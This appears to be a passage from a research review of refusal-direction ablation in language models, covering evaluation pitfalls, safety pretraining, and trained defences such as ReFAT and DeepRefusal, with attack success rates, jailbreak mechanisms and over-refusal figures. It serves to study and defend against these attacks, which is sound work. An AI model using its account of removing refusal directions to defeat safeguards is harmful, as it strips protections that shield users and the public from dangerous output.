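| Test ordinary abilities after the edit | A broken model looks like a safe one |

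The random direction mainly guards against a false report of failure. A stricter control removes a direction that carries a lot of the activation's variation, and *Skin-Deep* adds some evidence on it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating the direction of greatest variation barely changed refusals, from 86 of 100 to 84, while ablating the difference-in-means direction reduced them to 68. So in Qwen, removing a major component of the variation was not enough to cause the larger drop.

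The same experiment shows that removing a direction can increase refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the fourth-largest direction of variation raised refusals from 14 to 32 out of 100. Ablating the difference in means changed nothing, while ablating the direction of greatest variation cut refusals to 2. A researcher who tried only the difference in means would have reported that Llama's refusals survived. But this model refused too few requests before the edits to be a good test subject.

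A test also needs enough prompts to detect a drop, because "no significant drop" may only mean that the test was small. In SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, one of the ablations cut refusals from 22 to 11 out of 100, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 15 to 31 and 6 to 19. Lee and colleagues count a drop only if the intervals don't overlap, so this one didn't qualify. Their rule is strict because it treats the two results as separate samples, even though both come from the same prompts. Comparing the results prompt by prompt could detect smaller effects.

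A tester has to check whether the edited model can still write coherent answers, which general benchmarks can measure. To show that the model resembles C, the tester also has to show that it specifically lacks the dangerous knowledge. If it answers ordinary chemistry questions well after ablation but gets weapons questions wrong, that is better evidence of missing knowledge than if it does badly on everything.

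### Causal concentration

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measure how much a model's refusal depends on one direction. Their measure, which they call causal concentration, is the relative drop in refusals after ablation:

concentration = 1 − (refusal rate after ablation) / (refusal rate before)

The concentration is 1 if ablation stops every refusal, as in Model A, and 0 if it stops none, as in Model B when the edit removes only the first signal. Model C also scores 1, because the formula does not include harm.

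They used the measure to study how safety training holds up when developers fine-tune a model for other work. They trained Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. Ordinary fine-tuning on these harmless tasks made both models give more harmful answers. To prevent this, the researchers mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 training examples for each task.

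They used those 500 examples in two ways. In supervised replay, the model learned to produce the written answers, which were refusals of 350 harmful requests and helpful replies to 150 harmless ones. In distillation, it learned to match the original model's token scores on the same examples. Some models received both kinds of training.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate before ablation | Causal concentration |
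|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned on tasks only | 64% | 0.65 |
| With supervised replay | 100% | 0.06 |
| With distillation | 98% | 0.71 |
| With both | 95% | 0.54 |

After ablation, the original model would still refuse about 30 percent of the harmful prompts, and the supervised-replay model about 94 percent. By these figures, the supervised-replay model looks much like Model B. Several of the usual errors are also unlikely. The researchers re-estimated the direction for every model and tested it on 60 held-out prompts. When they repeated the training with three random seeds for one task order, the concentration under supervised replay stayed at 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

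They do not conclude that refusal had spread over more dimensions, because they estimated the direction at one fixed layer and removed only that direction. Refusal might instead have moved to a different direction, which they would have found by looking elsewhere. If so, the model would still be like A, and the tester would have removed the wrong signal.

The choice of prompts may also have weakened the estimate. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions that sound dangerous. The supervised-replay model refused about 25 percent of them, compared with 5 percent for the original model. Its average activation for harmless prompts therefore included some prompts it refused, which would cancel part of the refusal signal. But the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless prompts would have shrunk only from about 92 to 75 percentage points, which seems too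 small a change to explain a fall in concentration from 0.69 to 0.06.

Supervised replay and distillation differed less in Mistral (0.19 against 0.32), but the difference was clear again in Gemma 2 9B (0.15 against 0.59). Supervised replay also led to more refusals of innocent questions. The researchers did not report how harmful the answers were after ablation.

Concentration is a ratio, so it can be misleading when a model refuses few prompts before ablation. The Mistral model with no safety examples refused only 15 percent of the 60 harmful prompts. Its concentration was −0.29, which means refusals rose from about 9 to about 12 after ablation. Across three seeds, concentration averaged −0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so even the sign is uncertain.

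Apart from sampling error, the measured concentration is a lower bound on the share of refusals that the best single direction would remove. A concentration of 0.7 shows that one direction can remove 70 percent of refusals, but a concentration of 0.06 shows only that the direction tested removes few, and a better direction might remove more.

### Predicting fragility from an unedited model

Causal concentration requires a tester to carry out the ablation. Lee and colleagues wanted a warning sign that researchers could compute beforehand from the activations of the unmodified model. Their Geometric Fragility Score compares a chat model with its base model. At each layer l, they find the direction v(l) along which activations vary much more in the chat model than in the base model. The score is

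GFS = sum over layers of (l / L) × |d(l)| × (1 − |cos(v(l), r(l))|)

where L is the number of layers and r(l) is the difference-in-means direction at layer l. The term d(l) measures how well v(l) separates harmful from harmless prompts, as the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The first factor gives later layers more weight. The last factor reduces the score when v(l) lies close to the refusal direction.

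In a two-layer model where d is 2 at the first layer and 4 at the second, the score is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 5 if v is perpendicular to r at both layers. If the cosine is 0.5 at both, the score falls to 2.5. A high score therefore means that the chat model separates harmful from harmless prompts strongly along directions other than the refusal direction. Lee and colleagues treat such a model as more fragile.

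They tested this against later fine-tuning on harmless instructions, not against ablation. Among the five models that were safe at the start, Gemma 2 9B had the lowest score, 1.32, and the others ranged from 1.47 to 2.29. After fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, the other four complied with all 50 harmful test prompts, while Gemma complied with an average of 68 percent over three runs (range 48 to 80 percent).

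With five models, the one with the lowest score would also be the safest by chance one time in five. Gemma's advantage was also inconsistent, because it had complied with every harmful prompt after training on 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150 examples. Lee and colleagues describe the result as an association at the endpoint, not a calibrated forecast, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

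For ablation, the single-direction account suggests that the score might even predict the opposite of what happens. A low score can mean that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts mostly along the refusal direction, and removing that direction should defeat such a model more easily. Among the four models for which Lee and colleagues report the overlap between v and the refusal direction, Gemma had the largest. Its refusals hardly changed under their one-layer ablation, but that edit was too weak to settle whether the prediction holds.

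In Labunets's measurements on OLMo-2 1B, the first fine-tuned version of the model closely matched the later ones in the direction, length and stable rank of its refusal signal, but ablation removed substantially fewer refusals from it. This is another reason for caution, because these geometric measurements didn't show what made ablation more effective on the later versions.

### Small changes that reverse a durability claim

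Research on fine-tuning attacks shows that a test can easily overstate how well a defence works. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested two published defences. One, RepNoise, trains a model so that its activations on harmful material resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other, TAR, is meant to remove knowledge about weapons and keep fine-tuning from restoring it. Its developers had tested it against 28 attacks of up to 5,000 training steps.

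Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the same released model, code, data and scoring as the original study. The only change was that they shuffled the attacker's training examples. The original test used a fixed order, so it gave the same result every time. Over five runs with different random orders, the attack could succeed. Changing the random seed was also enough to break TAR.

Qi and colleagues could also reverse the outcome by running the same attack with a different implementation of the training code, slightly altering its settings, or changing the template around the test prompts. Changing the template can affect the results of ablation tests too, as the large effect of Llama-2's default system prompt showed.

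Qi and colleagues also warn about claims that a model resembles C. They report that models often retain supposedly unlearned knowledge in a form that is easy to recover. Accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, was sometimes unrelated to whether the knowledge was gone. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an ablated model can do no harm.

Measuring a model only before and after an attack can miss a failure in between. *TamperTest* instead tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single measure of resistance. In *Skin-Deep*, for example, a tester who checked the Gemma model only at 0 and 200 examples would have seen harmful compliance rise from 2 to 68 percent, but missed that it reached 100 percent after 10 examples. An ablation study could similarly report refusal and harm after removing one direction,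 then two, then three.

Surviving one kind of attack is also weak evidence that a model will survive another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that research on tamper resistance has concentrated too much on fine-tuning, when people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources. Results for ablation are also hard to generalise. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that whether the newer one resisted refusal removal depended on the pair, the method and the budget.

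Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to the attacks they have tested, and compare this to how certifiers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. To make a comparable claim about ablation, a tester would state how they estimated the direction, how many directions they removed and at which layers, how many runs they made, and how the edit affected both refusals and harmful answers.

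## What happened when safety-pretrained models were ablated

The single-direction account makes a less definite prediction about safety pretraining than about ordinary refusal training. A model trained on warnings and refusals from the start might develop several independent mechanisms for refusal, or it might still refuse through one direction. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this on six small models whose pretraining data contained different safety ingredients. The models with the most ingredients kept most of their refusals after ablation. The researchers think the ingredients spread safety over many features of the model, but the experiment doesn't establish this, and the ablation may have missed the refusal direction in some models.

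### The ingredients of safety pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained the six models for *Safety Pretraining* (2025). Each is a version of SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 600 billion tokens. To prepare the data, they scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using the higher of two automated classifiers' ratings. This method is more likely to mislabel safe text as unsafe than the reverse.

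The simplest ingredient is filtering, which keeps only text that scores 0. Maini and colleagues also had a Llama model rewrite riskier text as over 100 billion tokens of educational material in a dozen formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

Maini and colleagues turned the most harmful texts, those scoring 4 or 5, into refusal dialogues. One speaker asks for something harmful, and the other politely declines, explains why, and sometimes suggests an alternative. The speakers have varied names and roles, such as student and teacher, so the refusals aren't limited to chats with an assistant. They then rewrote these dialogues as articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education data.

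The last ingredient is a harmfulness tag, a special token that the researchers inserted at random positions in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. The tags make up about 5 percent of an unsafe passage, so a model trained on them learns to predict a tag wherever the text is unsafe. SafeBeam, a decoding method that anyone running the model can leave off, uses these predictions during generation. At each step it compares several possible continuations and discards the half after which a tag is most probable.

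Rewriting deliberately preserves the facts in a text, so unlike some other filtering projects, this recipe isn't mainly meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. If a safety-pretrained model holds up under ablation, it is more likely because it still refuses or answers cautiously than because it lacks the knowledge.

Maini and colleagues fine-tuned every version, including the one pretrained on unfiltered text, on ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. For versions with tags, they also included some tagged examples. All the versions therefore had refusal training and differed mainly in their pretraining.

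### What the ingredients did under harmless fine-tuning

Just after safety fine-tuning, all versions had attack success rates near zero. Maini and colleagues then trained them further on school mathematics problems, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. After this training, the versions' attack success rates differed.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
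|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Safe text only | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. Filtering also can't stop a model from combining harmless facts into something harmful. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues therefore insert short reflections on safety into the pretraining text, so that the model learns to monitor what it has just read.

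Each row of the table adds an intervention to the row above, so we can't tell what refusal dialogues or tags would achieve alone. The tags needed to be in the pretraining data. When Maini and colleagues pretrained a model normally and introduced tags only in fine-tuning, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30 percent.

We can't infer from these results how the models respond to ablation. Mathematics training changes the weights without specifically targeting refusal, while ablation removes the component that refusal is supposed to depend on. Safety pretraining could make that component larger, and so harder for unrelated training to erode, without making it any harder to remove by ablation.

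### Ten models and their ablated copies

Agnihotri and colleagues tested six of these versions along with four general-purpose chat models: the standard SmolLM2, GLM-4 9B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B. They made an ablated copy of each, for a total of 20 models. Every model responded to the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 labelled the 2,000 responses as refusals or non-refusals.

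| Model | Refusals of harmful prompts after ablation |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe and rewritten text | Fell substantially, from the highest starting point of the six |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus tags | Stayed high, with a small change |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus refusal dialogues | Held up better than without the dialogues |
| All of these ingredients | Stayed high, with the smallest change of the six |
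| Standard SmolLM2 | Fell sharply |
| GLM-4 9B | Fell |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fell further than GLM-4 |
| Qwen3 14B | Did not fall |

Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low in all the models, before and after the edit.

Of the six models, the one trained on safe and rewritten text was the best at refusing harmful prompts before ablation, but it was one of the more fragile under ablation. Ablation is therefore worth testing separately, since a developer who compared only the unedited models' refusals would have picked this one.

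Versions with more ingredients generally did better both here and in the mathematics experiment, which is some reason to take the result seriously. But these versions may simply refuse more firmly, which would help against many kinds of disturbance.

### Whether refusal-only training is the most fragile

Agnihotri and colleagues write in their introduction that "refusal-only interventions are the most fragile to abliteration", but none of their models is clearly refusal-only. The model trained on refusal dialogues was also trained on filtered and rewritten text, and adding the dialogues made it more robust.

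The version pretrained on unfiltered text is the closest to a refusal-only model, because its only safety intervention was the safety examples in its fine-tuning. It lost refusals under ablation, as the single-direction account predicts. The claim about refusal-only models is therefore defensible if "refusal-only" means ordinary pretraining followed by refusal training, but not if it refers to refusal dialogues in pretraining data. Even under the first definition, the results don't show that this version was the most fragile, because the versions pretrained on safe text, and on safe and rewritten text, also lost refusals.

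A fair test of refusal dialogues would add them to unfiltered text and change nothing else. The comparison for tags has a similar problem, because the tagged versions also differed in their fine-tuning data. The version numbers in the released models' names suggest that the model with every ingredient was fine-tuned on a later mixture than the other five, so its advantage might come partly from changes to that mixture.

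### What 50 prompts can show

If a model refuses 25 of 50 harmful prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its refusal rate on similar prompts runs from about 37 to 63 percent. A fall from 45 refusals to 10 would be far too large to blame on the choice of prompts. Small differences between versions are another matter. Suppose one ablated version refuses 42 prompts and another refuses 38. The gap is 8 percentage points, and its margin of error is

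1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 50 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.16

or about 16 points either way. Using the same prompts for both models would usually narrow this somewhat, but a gap of four prompts would still say little about which version was more robust. The sharp fall in the standard SmolLM2 is therefore much better evidence than the order of the three best versions, which all changed relatively little.

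The interval also covers only variation from the choice of prompts, not variation between training runs, since each ingredient mixture has only one trained model. Agnihotri and colleagues report no error bars and give the reason as "Too expensive". Repeating the pretraining would be expensive, but confidence intervals can be calculated from the existing counts. Repeating the ablation with different prompts would also have been fairly cheap, since GPT-5's labels for the whole study cost $5.07.

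### How well the judges agreed with people

To choose a judge, Agnihotri and colleagues had two people label all 20 models' answers to ten prompts, five harmful and five harmless. The annotators didn't know which model wrote which answer. They agreed on 195 of the 200 answers, so people can usually recognise a refusal.

GPT-5's results correlated with the human results at about 0.98. GLM-4 reached about 0.79, and a rule that searches for refusal phrases reached about 0.75. The smaller open judges did worse, and gpt-oss-20b had a negative correlation. A model of that size seems unlikely to label refusals backwards, so the cause may have been its output format.

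These correlations compare each model's total refusals, not the labels on individual answers, and mistakes can cancel out in a total. If a person marks the first and second of ten answers as refusals, and a judge marks the third and fourth, their totals match but they agree on only six answers. Harmless prompts also help raise the correlation, since nearly every model answers them and most judges label those answers correctly. GPT-5 is probably still a good judge of plain refusals, but 0.98 isn't its accuracy, and five harmful prompts per model are too few to show whether it makes more mistakes on some versions than on others.

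The phrase-matching rule overcounted refusals because it included answers that opened with a standard disclaimer and then helped. The keyword judge in *Look Before You Steer* undercounted refusals. The bias of such a rule depends on how the models write, so it can change when an edit changes their style. Smaller models used as judges tended to miss indirect refusals.

The hardest answers to label either gave real guidance after a warning or changed the subject to general safety advice. This could matter for the ranking, because rewriting trains a model on similar text. When asked about a dangerous activity, such a model might explain why it is dangerous without giving instructions for it. GPT-5 was told to count safety advice as a refusal if it didn't fulfil the request, but to count any partial attempt as a non-refusal. A harmless explanation of the topic could get either label. Some of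 the refusals that the rewriting version lost may have become harmless explanations, and the study didn't score whether answers were harmful.

### Asking a model whether it refused

Agnihotri and colleagues also asked models to label whether answers from their own family were refusals, since a model that could do this reliably could serve as a cheap monitor. But SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all their answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including many that GPT-5 labelled as non-refusals. Qwen3's labels gave perfect or nearly perfect refusal rates, which GPT-5's labels also contradicted. When the answers came from ablated models, several models made the opposite mistake and labelled refusals as non-refusals.

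Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that models "fail to reliably recognize their own refusal state after abliteration", but the judge labels they report all came from unedited models. When an unedited GLM-4 labels an answer from its ablated copy, its mistakes are not evidence of what the ablated copy could recognise.

A judge that calls almost every answer to a harmful prompt a refusal could be relying too much on the prompt and too little on the answer, so the failures may have nothing to do with self-knowledge. Pairing harmful prompts with answers that plainly comply would test this. This kind of monitoring would mainly help companies that host open models or build them into products, since home users can leave it off.

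### A calculation that can miss the refusal direction

The more serious doubt concerns the edit. Arditi and colleagues used the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Agnihotri and colleagues instead describe subtracting each set's mean from its activations, pooling the two sets, and taking the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation). They then subtract from each activation a multiple of its component along that direction.

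Subtracting each set's own average removes the difference between the two averages, which is what the tester wants to find. In an example with four activations of two entries each, the first entry separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the second reflects something irrelevant, such as prompt length.

| Prompt | Activation | Minus its set's average | Activation after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
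| Harmful | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Harmful | (4, −3) | (0, −3) | (4, 0) |
| Harmless | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless | (0, −3) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |

The harmful average is (4, 0) and the harmless average is (0, 0). After each group's average is subtracted from its points, the points vary only in the second entry, so the first principal component is (0, 1). Removing that component deletes irrelevant information and keeps the gap of 4 between harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the difference-in-means direction, (4, 0), would have closed the gap.

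The same thing happens with any number of prompts. With n prompts in each set and a difference in means d, the total squared variation along a unit direction u is

total(u) = within(u) + (n / 2) (u · d)²

where within(u) is the variation around each set's own average. Subtracting the averages separately removes the second term, which is the only one that contains d.

Subtracting one overall average from all the points keeps that term but doesn't guarantee the right answer. In the example, the total variation is 16 in the first entry and 36 in the second, so the first component would still be (0, 1). If the second entries were 1 and −1 instead of 3 and −3, the totals would be 16 and 4, and the method would find the refusal signal. Subtracting separate averages would give (0, 1) in both cases.

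This is a fault in the procedure as the paper describes it. Agnihotri and colleagues say they followed a public recipe, and their released code may not subtract the averages this way. Checking the code is the only way to find out whether the fault affected their results.

Llama 3.3, GLM-4 and the standard SmolLM2 refused less after the edit, so it clearly affected refusal. One explanation is that the code uses a more sensible method than the one described. The described method could also find a useful direction by luck. Some harmful prompts trigger refusal more strongly than others, so the harmful activations vary along the refusal direction even after their average is removed. If that variation is large enough, the first component will partly overlap with the refusal direction.

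The overlap would differ from model to model, and other experiments suggest that this happens with similar methods. In *Skin-Deep*, ablating the direction of greatest variation removed most refusals in a Llama model but very few in a Qwen model. Agnihotri and colleagues' results were similar, with Llama 3.3 losing many refusals and Qwen3 losing none. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found the reverse with their own form of PCA. These two other studies used different models and calculations, so they don't explain Agnihotri and colleagues' results, but together they are a good reason not to assume that a PCA direction is equally effective in every model.

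Agnihotri and colleagues note that earlier work had found Qwen2.5 highly susceptible to ablation. Qwen3 may have resisted the edit because its training gave it a more robust form of refusal, or because the edit missed its refusal direction. The same two explanations apply to the version of SmolLM2 with every ingredient. The edit worked on the standard SmolLM2, so it can work on a model of that size and design, but the direction is calculated separately for each version and the edit could still have missed it in this one. A direct way to decide between the explanations would be to remove the difference in means from the most robust version and check whether its refusals disappear.

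### Whether safety is spread across the model

Agnihotri and colleagues attribute their results to how each ingredient shapes the model's activations. They suggest that training that mainly teaches refusal phrases concentrates safety along one axis, while filtering, rewriting and tags spread it over many features, so that removing one direction leaves the rest. This explanation is plausible and fits what Jain and colleagues found about how fine-tuning concentrates unsafe activations. But Agnihotri and colleagues inferred the spreading from the refusals that survived, and didn't measure how concentrated the activations were in any of the six versions.

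A model can keep refusing after ablation even if its refusal signal isn't spread across several directions. In the toy model that refuses when its score exceeds 2, ablating a poorly estimated direction with a cosine of 0.75 removes about 56 percent of a signal. A single signal of strength 4 falls to 1.75, so the model answers, while one of strength 8 falls only to 3.5, so the model still refuses. If extra ingredients only strengthened the existing refusal signal, the results could look much as they did here, and ablating a better estimate of the direction would leave neither model refusing.

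Labunets linked the refusal direction to repetitive openings. Tags are even more repetitive, because the model learns to predict the same token for every unsafe passage, whatever its subject. By that argument, tag training should create a strong shared direction for "unsafe text".

That direction might differ from the refusal direction and still help the model refuse. The tagged versions would then resemble Model B, which has two signals and survives the loss of one. Removing one direction can't distinguish this explanation from the spreading explanation, but removing two could. Removing both the refusal direction and the tag direction should end most refusals if safety depends on those two, but leave many if safety is spread over many features. The stable rank that Labunets used could also show whether different harmful requests move a tagged model's activations in different directions or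 the same one.

### Introducing the safety data later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers varied when the safety data enters pretraining. They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three models switched from only safe text to a mixture with rewritten text and refusals after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout. The researchers ran the experiment with and without harmfulness tags.

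The best time to start depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent were the safest before and after instruction tuning, and those that started at about 20 percent stayed safest after training on mathematics. With SafeBeam, which relies on the tags, starting at the beginning was best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply after it has learned basic language, while learning to predict the tags reliably takes as much training as possible.

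Models that started seeing safety data later also saw less of it, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data didn't consistently make a model safer, so quantity alone is an unlikely explanation. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning, which is consistent with the poor result for filtering in the earlier study.

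That model also answered 6.0 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 12.7 percent for the model trained on rewritten text and refusals from the start. The two models' scores were much closer on other benchmarks. The TriviaQA difference is consistent with Maini and colleagues' aim of preserving facts through rewriting. It is also another reason to doubt that safety-pretrained models respond less harmfully after ablation because they know less.

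The evaluations covered harmful requests, adversarial suffixes, harmless fine-tuning, unnecessary refusals and general ability. None of them involved editing the model's activations, so they don't show whether starting earlier or later helps a model stay safe after ablation.

Sam and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations to tell safe web text from unsafe text. These worked better on models that had received the safety data earlier, especially with tags. A classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on how many directions carry the information, so this result doesn't show that safety was spread across more of them. Suppose unsafe text raises one entry of the activation by 3 units in one model, and nine entries by 1 unit each in another. The distance between safe and unsafe text is 3 in both, since √9 = 3. With equal, independent noise in every entry, the best linear classifier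 is equally accurate on both models. Ablating the difference in means would also close the gap between the averages in both, because the nine entries change together and so form a single direction.

Models that separated safe from unsafe text more clearly didn't always behave more safely. The models that had safety data from the start of pretraining separated the two best, but before mathematics training and with ordinary sampling, they were less safe than models that first got safety data 20 or 60 percent of the way through.

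## Training refusal to survive ablation

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model again to make it safer, but they can train or edit a finished chat model so that it keeps refusing when someone removes the refusal direction. Some defences train the model with the direction removed, some teach it to write longer refusals, and some hide the direction from anyone who tries to estimate it. Most work well when one direction is removed, but much worse when the tester removes several and estimates each one afresh. When Muhamed, Diab and Smith tried this on Llama 3 8B in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), the attack success rate reached 58 percent even against the best of the trained defences they compared.

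### Training while the direction is missing

Adversarial training looks for an attack that works on the current model, trains the model to resist it, and repeats. Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies this to activations. It searches for the change δ, within some size limit, that most favours a harmful answer, and then adjusts the weights so that the model responds safely anyway:

maximise over weights: [ minimum over δ of safety(h + δ) ]

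Searching for δ takes a lot of computation. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) estimate that LAT needs about 11 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning. They skip the search in their own method, ReFAT, by assuming that the worst change is removing the refusal direction.

Every four training steps, ReFAT computes the difference in means again from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts, because the direction shifts as the weights change. It then removes that direction from the activations of harmful requests about half the time. Whether or not the direction is there, the model has to learn to produce the written refusal. With p for the probability of removal, the loss for each set of examples is

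loss = −p log P(refusal | harmful request, r removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

Model A has one signal of strength 4 and a threshold of 2. Removing the signal lowers A's score to 0 and makes a refusal improbable, so the first term is large. Training can reduce this term only by building another signal that pushes the score above 2. After training, the model runs without edits.

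### Whether prompt attacks suppress the same direction

ReFAT is meant to protect against jailbreak prompts as well as ablation, which makes sense only if jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had seen this with one suffix on one small model. Yu and colleagues checked four kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, including automatically generated suffixes and templates written by people. For the jailbreaks that succeeded, they computed

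shift = (average activation with the jailbreak) − (average activation without it)

In all three models, the shift pointed away from the refusal direction far more than chance would explain. Restoring the component along that direction to its average for unmodified harmful requests mostly stopped the jailbreaks from working.

This second test has a weakness, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests too. Restoring it might therefore block an answer no matter how the jailbreak worked. Yu and colleagues report that the edit hardly affected ordinary conversation, with Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, falling from 7.24 to 7.07. The edit apparently didn't make the model refuse everything, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Marshall and colleagues. They made Llama 3 8B refuse a request for career advice by setting the same component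 to its average value on harmful requests.

Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible change. They compared refusal directions with 99 random ones and found that the refusal directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging. But random directions are as weak a comparison here as they are in ablation tests. The changes that LAT finds by searching would have been a much stronger one.

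### How well ReFAT worked

The table gives attack success rates after ablation. "More refusal training" means fine-tuning on the same data as ReFAT without removing anything.

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| More refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| LAT | 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

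The ReFAT version of Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6 percent of the requests without any attack, so ablation added less than three percentage points. ReFAT also made most of the jailbreaks less effective. On Gemma, for example, the success rate of automated suffixes fell from 61.4 to 11.6 percent. The side effects were small. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within a percentage point of the original in every model. Mistral answered 88.4 percent of the innocent questions from XSTest, down from 92.4 percent, and the other two models hardly changed.

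The ablated models' answers suggest that the defence lets a model recover after ablation has changed its opening words. Asked how to steal someone's identity, the ablated original Llama opens with "A sneaky question!" and starts listing steps. The ablated ReFAT version opens just as cheerfully, with "The old 'don't do this' alert!", but then declines. By contrast, the models that Qi, Panda and colleagues studied usually carried on with a harmful answer once they had begun it.

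Some suffixes still get past ReFAT by making the model respond in Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues suspect this works because the prompts used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform in language and style.

The ablation test removed one direction per layer. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they re-estimated these directions on the finished models. If they reused the original model's directions, the low figures might only show that the refusal signal had moved to a different direction.

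### Removing a fixed direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, did test with a re-estimated direction. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it. During fine-tuning, it decides at random where to remove that direction:

h′ = h − Q M (r · h) r

Q is 1 or 0 for a whole layer, and M is 1 or 0 for a single token at that layer. Each is 1 with probability p. They settled on p = 0.5, so the edit applies to any given activation about a quarter of the time. As in the experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues, some training examples begin with part of a harmful answer (here 20 to 25 tokens) and then turn into a refusal.

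They attacked each finished model twice, once with a direction taken from the model before DeepRefusal training and once with a newly estimated direction. These are the attack success rates.

| Model | Before DeepRefusal | After, old direction | After, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.8% | 0.0% | Not reported |

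A tester who used only the old direction on Llama 2 would have reported a perfect defence. But the new direction isn't always the stronger attack. Xie and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3 trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful content. On that model, the old direction succeeded 48.0 percent of the time and the new one 1.2 percent, so a careful tester would try both.

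On Llama 3, they also tried directions built in other ways, including with a linear classifier and with methods based on the work of Wollschläger and colleagues. None succeeded more than 1.3 percent of the time. These tests didn't include removing more and more directions together.

The most informative experiment varied p on Llama 3.

| p | Attack success, old direction | Attack success, new direction | Unnecessary refusals |
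|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model had largely stopped depending on the old direction, but removing a new one still defeated it about three quarters of the time. That is what one would expect if light training merely moved the refusal signal. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the new direction stopped working too. The price was more refusals of harmless requests, which reached almost half at p = 1. (Xie and colleagues give 0.2 percent in their main results and 3.3 percent here for what seems to be the same setting, so differences of a few points mean little.)

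At p = 0.5, Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU barely changed, but its GSM8K score fell from 75.4 to 72.4 percent and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Models trained with DeepRefusal wrongly refused between 8.5 and 30.5 percent of harmless requests, depending on the model. Xie and colleagues don't give rates for the original models, so it is unclear how much of this over-refusal the training caused.

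### A conflict over recomputing the direction

Xie and colleagues found that recomputing the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had, produced a weaker defence than using a fixed direction. Ablation succeeded 75.8 percent of the time on Llama 3. In principle, recomputing should strengthen the defence, because the model can't rely on a backup that works against only one fixed direction, but Xie and colleagues report that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed the tests of removal and addition.

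Small samples could cause this. In the earlier toy calculation of sampling error, a direction estimated from 32 prompts in each set would have a cosine of about 0.62 with the true direction, too low for ablating it to stop Model A from refusing. The model would keep using its old refusal signal, so training would do little to make it develop another.

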